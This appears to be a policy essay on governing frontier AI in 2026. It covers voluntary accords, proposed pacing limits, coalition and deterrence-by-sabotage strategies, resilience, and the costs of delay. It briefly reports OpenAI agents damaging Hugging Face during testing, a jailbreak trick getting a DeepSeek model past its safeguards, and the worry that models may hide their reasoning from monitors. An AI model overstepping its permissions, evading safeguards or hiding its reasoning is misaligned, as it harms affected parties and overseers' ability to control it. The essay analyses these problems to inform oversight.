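Companies also choose their own evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also says that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties do not show that either evaluator has softened a finding, and METR's report in November suggests that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic. But a rival deciding whether to slow down would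 probably trust the evaluators more if a public body had chosen them.

### The accord and two proposals for limits

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, but the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards.

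The accord does not limit the pace of development, so a company could comply fully and still race. But it includes companies that had shown less enthusiasm than Anthropic for outside scrutiny. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also quotes a line that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law.

By 30 November Amodei was arguing that voluntary action was not enough. He proposed five principles for legislation:

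1. Developers would assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block dangerous ones.
3. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
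5. Regulators would stop models from passing certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The fourth principle is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If developers had to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, there could be at most four generations a year, however fast the research became. A 60-day wait would allow six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has voluntarily begun would still allow 26. Developers could also keep using older models during the wait, or make many improvements that were each too small to count as "significantly more capable".

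On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They argue that people may be unable to control an AI that is far beyond their understanding, even if it fully shares its makers' aims. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Researchers now do this partly by reading a model's written reasoning, but Brockman warns that advanced models may do more of their computing without writing it down.

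OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. For example, if a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

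Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. So a model could become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. Diario TI also notes that the proposal does not say what the first limit would be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman has called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

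Amodei would put limits into law, while OpenAI would have the labs agree on them. OpenAI's approach could start sooner, but unlike Amodei's, it risks violating antitrust law, because companies that agreed to hold back any model above a threshold would be agreeing to limit output.

None of the promises that companies made in 2026 legally obliges them to slow down. Some are much easier to check than others:

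| Promise | Who could check it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | The public, from what METR publishes | METR began in October |
| Anthropic: no pretraining of the next model until January | METR | Under way, by Anthropic's account |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait before a new model helps with research | METR | Begun, by Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | The public, if the evaluators can publish freely | Promised in September, with publication rights in dispute in October |
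| OpenAI: publish its perplexity over time | Nobody outside, because the figures come from internal code | Announced |
| OpenAI: never build superintelligence that takes control from people | Nobody, until there is an agreed test | Too early to judge |
| Six companies: audits under the accord | The auditor that each company chooses | Outside evaluators at work at Anthropic |

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November, so investors could sue if it misled them about its delay. It could still end the delay whenever it liked, as long as it was honest about doing so.

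### Too self-interested or too weak?

Karpf's complaint that the AI industry should not regulate itself has support on the right as well. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's rules would create a cartel, because established companies can afford to comply and newcomers cannot. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off.

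The companies reply that the rules would apply only at the frontier. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold should be exempt from licences and audits. This would protect small developers, but only until they came close enough to compete with the leaders. Amodei also says that regulation should cover every American frontier company, including his own. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would be the biggest setback for whichever company was furthest ahead in using AI to build AI, which may well be Anthropic. The companies' conflict of interest does not by itself make the proposals wrong.

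Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Aguirre wants all work on recursive self-improvement to stop. People who believe that nobody can make superintelligence safe think a six-week delay would only postpone disaster. Amodei thinks careful developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He also relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt good practices to avoid losing staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators fits this account. But evaluators do not directly slow a company down, and imitation seems to work less well for restraint that would slow it down. Hassabis supported Amodei's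 essay in September, yet Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

### How long one company can hold back

Amodei calls his six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic now works twice as fast as it did a year ago, as METR estimates, a six-week delay loses as much progress as about twelve weeks would have then. The loss may be smaller, since a company can improve its existing models and plan the next one while it waits to start pretraining.

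Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it raised $81 billion by going public. Other news may have contributed to the rise, and the company had not yet lost any customers because of the delay, since it was still selling its current models. It would lose customers later in 2027 if a competitor released a clearly better model while Anthropic's next one was still in training.

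The 2026 pauses whose length is known lasted, or are expected to last, for weeks. A leading company can evidently manage a pause that short, but no company has yet held back long enough to lose its place, so nobody knows whether its investors would tolerate a six-month pause. Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend its delay will be a better test than the original delay, because an extension would mean giving up more of its lead without any promise that Google or OpenAI would wait.

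## Would a narrower arrangement be enough, or safer?

If companies can hold back for only a few weeks at a time, and governments have so far agreed mainly to talk, the world may have to manage without a global agreement on limits. Some people would prefer to rely on a coalition of democracies that stays ahead, on each power's ability to sabotage the other, or on better defences against harm from AI. Others object to global limits because of what people might lose under them or who might control them.

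### A coalition that stays ahead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a coalition by describing two versions of the year 2028. In the first, the United States and its allies have a lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic thinks is possible. China cannot match a 2028 breakthrough until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to strengthen their defences and write the rules. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has adopted AI in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States has, and many poorer countries depend on cheap Chinese data centres.

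Anthropic mainly fears that AI could make repression easier for dictatorships. Repression has always required large numbers of people to watch, censor and arrest others, and AI could replace many of them. Anthropic also argues that a close race is less safe, because companies hurry their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. Chinese developers also appear to take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. A wide lead would give American developers time to be careful, and Anthropic thinks it would also give Beijing more reason to bargain.

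In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes turning that lead into an alliance. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to everyone else. They would coordinate their safety rules, help defend one another and refuse to use AI for repression. The coalition would start with democracies and admit any country that met its standards, ideally growing to include the whole world. It could therefore lead to global coordination, on terms set by its first members.

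The plan depends on the chip advantage lasting. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

### When defence looks like attack

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. Missile defence is a standard example. It only shoots down missiles, but a country that has it could attack others without fearing retaliation.

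The coalition strategy could have the same effect. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He uses the comparison to argue that democracies should lead, but Chinese officials could take it as a reason to stop them from doing so.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments know this. On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished.

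They can think of only three ways for America to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, so America would not need to race either. America might keep the project secret, but the project would need enormous buildings and power supplies, and even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Security good enough to stop Chinese spies from stealing the model would protect America's lead, but it would also give Beijing more reason to use force.

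In one example, the US government estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would lead it not to build, even though some risk of cheating remained.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will too. But they also assume that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. If that outcome were worth −50 instead of 0, the state would have to be about 86% sure. They therefore argue more convincingly that racing is dangerous than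 that trust would be easy to establish.

Supporters of the coalition have two good replies. First, China was already competing before the chip controls, having launched its main industrial plan and national chip fund years earlier. Second, Anthropic says "race" is misleading because there is no finish line. If AI confers power gradually, China would never face a moment when it had to attack or lose permanently. But a gradual advantage would give the coalition less power over China than Amodei's comparison with swordsmen suggests.

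Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy or the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies. They worry that an American effort to win a race could start one. China's public behaviour is limited evidence, though, because a well-hidden programme would look much the same.

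Whether the coalition strategy helps depends on China's motives. If China is pursuing superintelligence for its own reasons, denying it chips gains time for everyone else. If it is mainly reacting to the United States, the same policy makes it try harder and become less trusting. Both motives probably play a part, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how much each one matters.

A coalition could still share what it learns about safety with rivals. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment methods in the same way, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence. This requires no treaty and would give Beijing some evidence of American intentions, but it would not slow either country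 down.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman fear that a state would attack its rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to use the threat of such an attack to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that no great power could tolerate a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the system would endanger other powers whether or not the rival could control it. Each power would threaten to sabotage such a project, so none would start one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

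A state could raise the pressure in steps:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil its training runs.
3. Hackers openly attack its data centres or their power supply.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Deterrence is attractive because it does not require a long negotiation or much trust. It would also be hard to escape. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and a disloyal employee could still sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. The result might be a stalemate that postponed superintelligence, which a pacing agreement would also aim to do.

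A state must first detect the rival's project. This could be difficult if the decisive advance is a better algorithm, and even a short delay could be damaging once AI is speeding up the research. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that an undiscovered flaw in an office messaging program may be enough to do it. They add that the threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections.

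The threshold for sabotage is harder to settle. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that AI progress has no line as clear as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would spare data centres that only serve customers and target projects that seek dominance, especially through fully automated research. But automation happens gradually. METR thinks Anthropic doubled its pace of development in a year, which the US government might consider good business and the Chinese government might consider a bid for dominance.

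Escalation is the most serious objection. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers, the only remaining deterrent would be missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But they think one might if it could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that each side announce in advance how it would respond to particular actions, build its data centres far from cities and promise not to fortify them. The superpowers accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they limited their missile defences.

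Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that training runs often go wrong for unclear reasons, because sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary fault. But secret sabotage doesn't deter a country that fails to recognize it. And once a country expected sabotage, it might blame a rival for an accidental fault.

Deterrence works only if a government can find a dangerous project in time and disable it without starting a war. That would take much of the same monitoring as a treaty, and shared rules about what each side may do. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for both, so their plan seems more like a way of enforcing coordination than an alternative to it. It also depends on awareness of the stakes. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not risk a conflict to prevent it, and rivals will know that the threat is empty.

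### Defences and ordinary regulation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will suddenly give anyone so much power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. The last step is slow because organisations have to change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners first had to redesign them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy on a similar timescale. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had large effects.

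They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very clever system can do only what people give it the access and authority to do, so people can limit it through audits, monitoring and restricted permissions. Regulators would treat AI in medicine, transport or finance much like other products.

They call the general policy resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They would put many of the defences outside the models. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud. They think confining AI to a few developers would reduce resilience, because everyone would then depend on those few. Most of this programme needs no agreement between the United States and China.

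The release of Claude Mythos gives them some support. According to Anthropic, developers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers could have used the same flaws, but Firefox's developers had the model first because Anthropic had restricted access to it, which is the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that browsers receive frequent updates, while some power and water systems go years without one. Defenders would be even worse off against an engineered virus, which could spread long before anyone had a vaccine.

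The attack on Hugging Face fits the "normal technology" view less well. OpenAI's agents acted while the company was testing them, so slow adoption of AI in the rest of the economy made no difference. The view's supporters can fairly reply that the damage was small and that OpenAI then tightened its controls, as companies do after industrial accidents. But a larger accident of the same kind might not leave time to tighten controls.

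Armies may also adopt AI faster than hospitals or factories. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new ability into military use within weeks. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who stresses that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Those steps should slow new drones, but they offer less protection against software that finds flaws in other software.

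Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), written with forecasters from the AI Futures Project who expect much faster change. They agreed that if developers built and deployed "strong AGI" in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The two groups disagree about whether strong AGI is likely to arrive soon.

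Their case for resilience therefore depends on society having time to adapt before AI systems gain dangerous abilities. AI advanced quickly in 2026, but it has not yet transformed the economy or given one country control over the others, so both forecasts are still possible. Better defences would be useful under either forecast, but they can substitute for limits only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the time available.

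### Could a global authority become the danger?

An authority able to stop any AI project on Earth would have to monitor every large data centre and, under the strictest proposals, many researchers too. A dictator could use that monitoring. People can sometimes flee a national dictatorship or get help from abroad, but under a global one they could do neither. The authority's officials might also exempt their own projects and end up with the only superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some opponents of chip controls already fear a "one-world government".

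But a world without limits has a similar danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory in a race to superintelligence might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect, because the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners. That would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Racing would increase the danger because the project would have to be quick and secret.

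A single world laboratory would own a superintelligence, whereas a body that inspects chips and forbids certain training runs would not. The inspection body's members could separate the people who inspect from the people who decide, and make its powers lapse unless they renewed them. They could also limit its powers as Amodei proposes for an American regulator, which could block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research, with protections against political favouritism. It would be harder, though, to find a court that could enforce such limits on an international body.

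Whether such a body could stay narrow depends on how much computing power a dangerous project requires. As long as such a project needs a huge data centre, inspectors can leave almost everyone alone. If better algorithms made it possible on ordinary computers, enforcement would have to extend to offices and homes, and the fear of abuse would be much harder to answer.

### What delay would cost

Limits might also delay great benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient considering an operation that might kill him, when his severe heart disease will kill him without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and even ageing.

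Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. People alive today can then expect to live longer with a launch than without one if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

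That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. His answer is usually under ten years, and often much less, because a long wait is unnecessary if safety research advances very quickly and pointless if it advances very slowly. He suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

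For example, suppose the risk is 20% today and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Using Bostrom's life expectancies and assuming the same chance of dying each year until the launch, the best time to launch would be about three years from now. Waiting 20 years would be worse for people alive today than launching immediately, because nearly 40% of them would die before the launch. On these numbers, his argument supports a longer slowdown than the year or two that Amodei has discussed, but not the 20-year prohibition that *A Narrow Path* proposes.

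The result depends on counting only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that this leaves out future generations, who would never exist if superintelligence killed everyone. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. He guesses, without survey data, that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of extinction in return for a thousand years of life. Still, Bostrom's model does not account for what risks people would agree to.

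Bostrom limits his conclusion in a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that other important factors would matter in deciding which timing is best overall. In 2003, he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they made extinction less likely.

Delay could also be risky for future generations, since superintelligence might protect them from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if AI is more dangerous than the other threats combined, and to increase it if AI is less dangerous.

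For people alive today, the best time to launch depends heavily on how much safer AI would become with each year of waiting, and nobody has measured that rate. In the example, launching at once would be better if research removed only 2% of the remaining risk each year instead of 20%.

### Cheats and incumbents

Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary halt, because armed forces want some of the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking. They call a treaty without verification "toothless".

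Katzke and Futerman think cheating would be easier to detect than this suggests. A project to build superintelligence would be much larger than most civilian AI projects, and no country would depend on its product yet, so a treaty could single it out. They accept that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could remove this advantage.

Hidden projects would weaken the alternatives too. A coalition that can't see what China is building doesn't know how large its own lead is, and a saboteur has to find a data centre before attacking it. But undetected cheating does more damage when the honest side has slowed down. How much more depends on how far a small secret project could get before somebody found it.

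The complaint that limits protect whoever is already ahead is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to the coalition, which would deliberately keep chips from outsiders. Under a global agreement, outsiders could at least bargain over the terms. The rules can exempt newcomers only as long as cheap models lack dangerous abilities, so the complaint becomes stronger if those abilities spread beyond the frontier.
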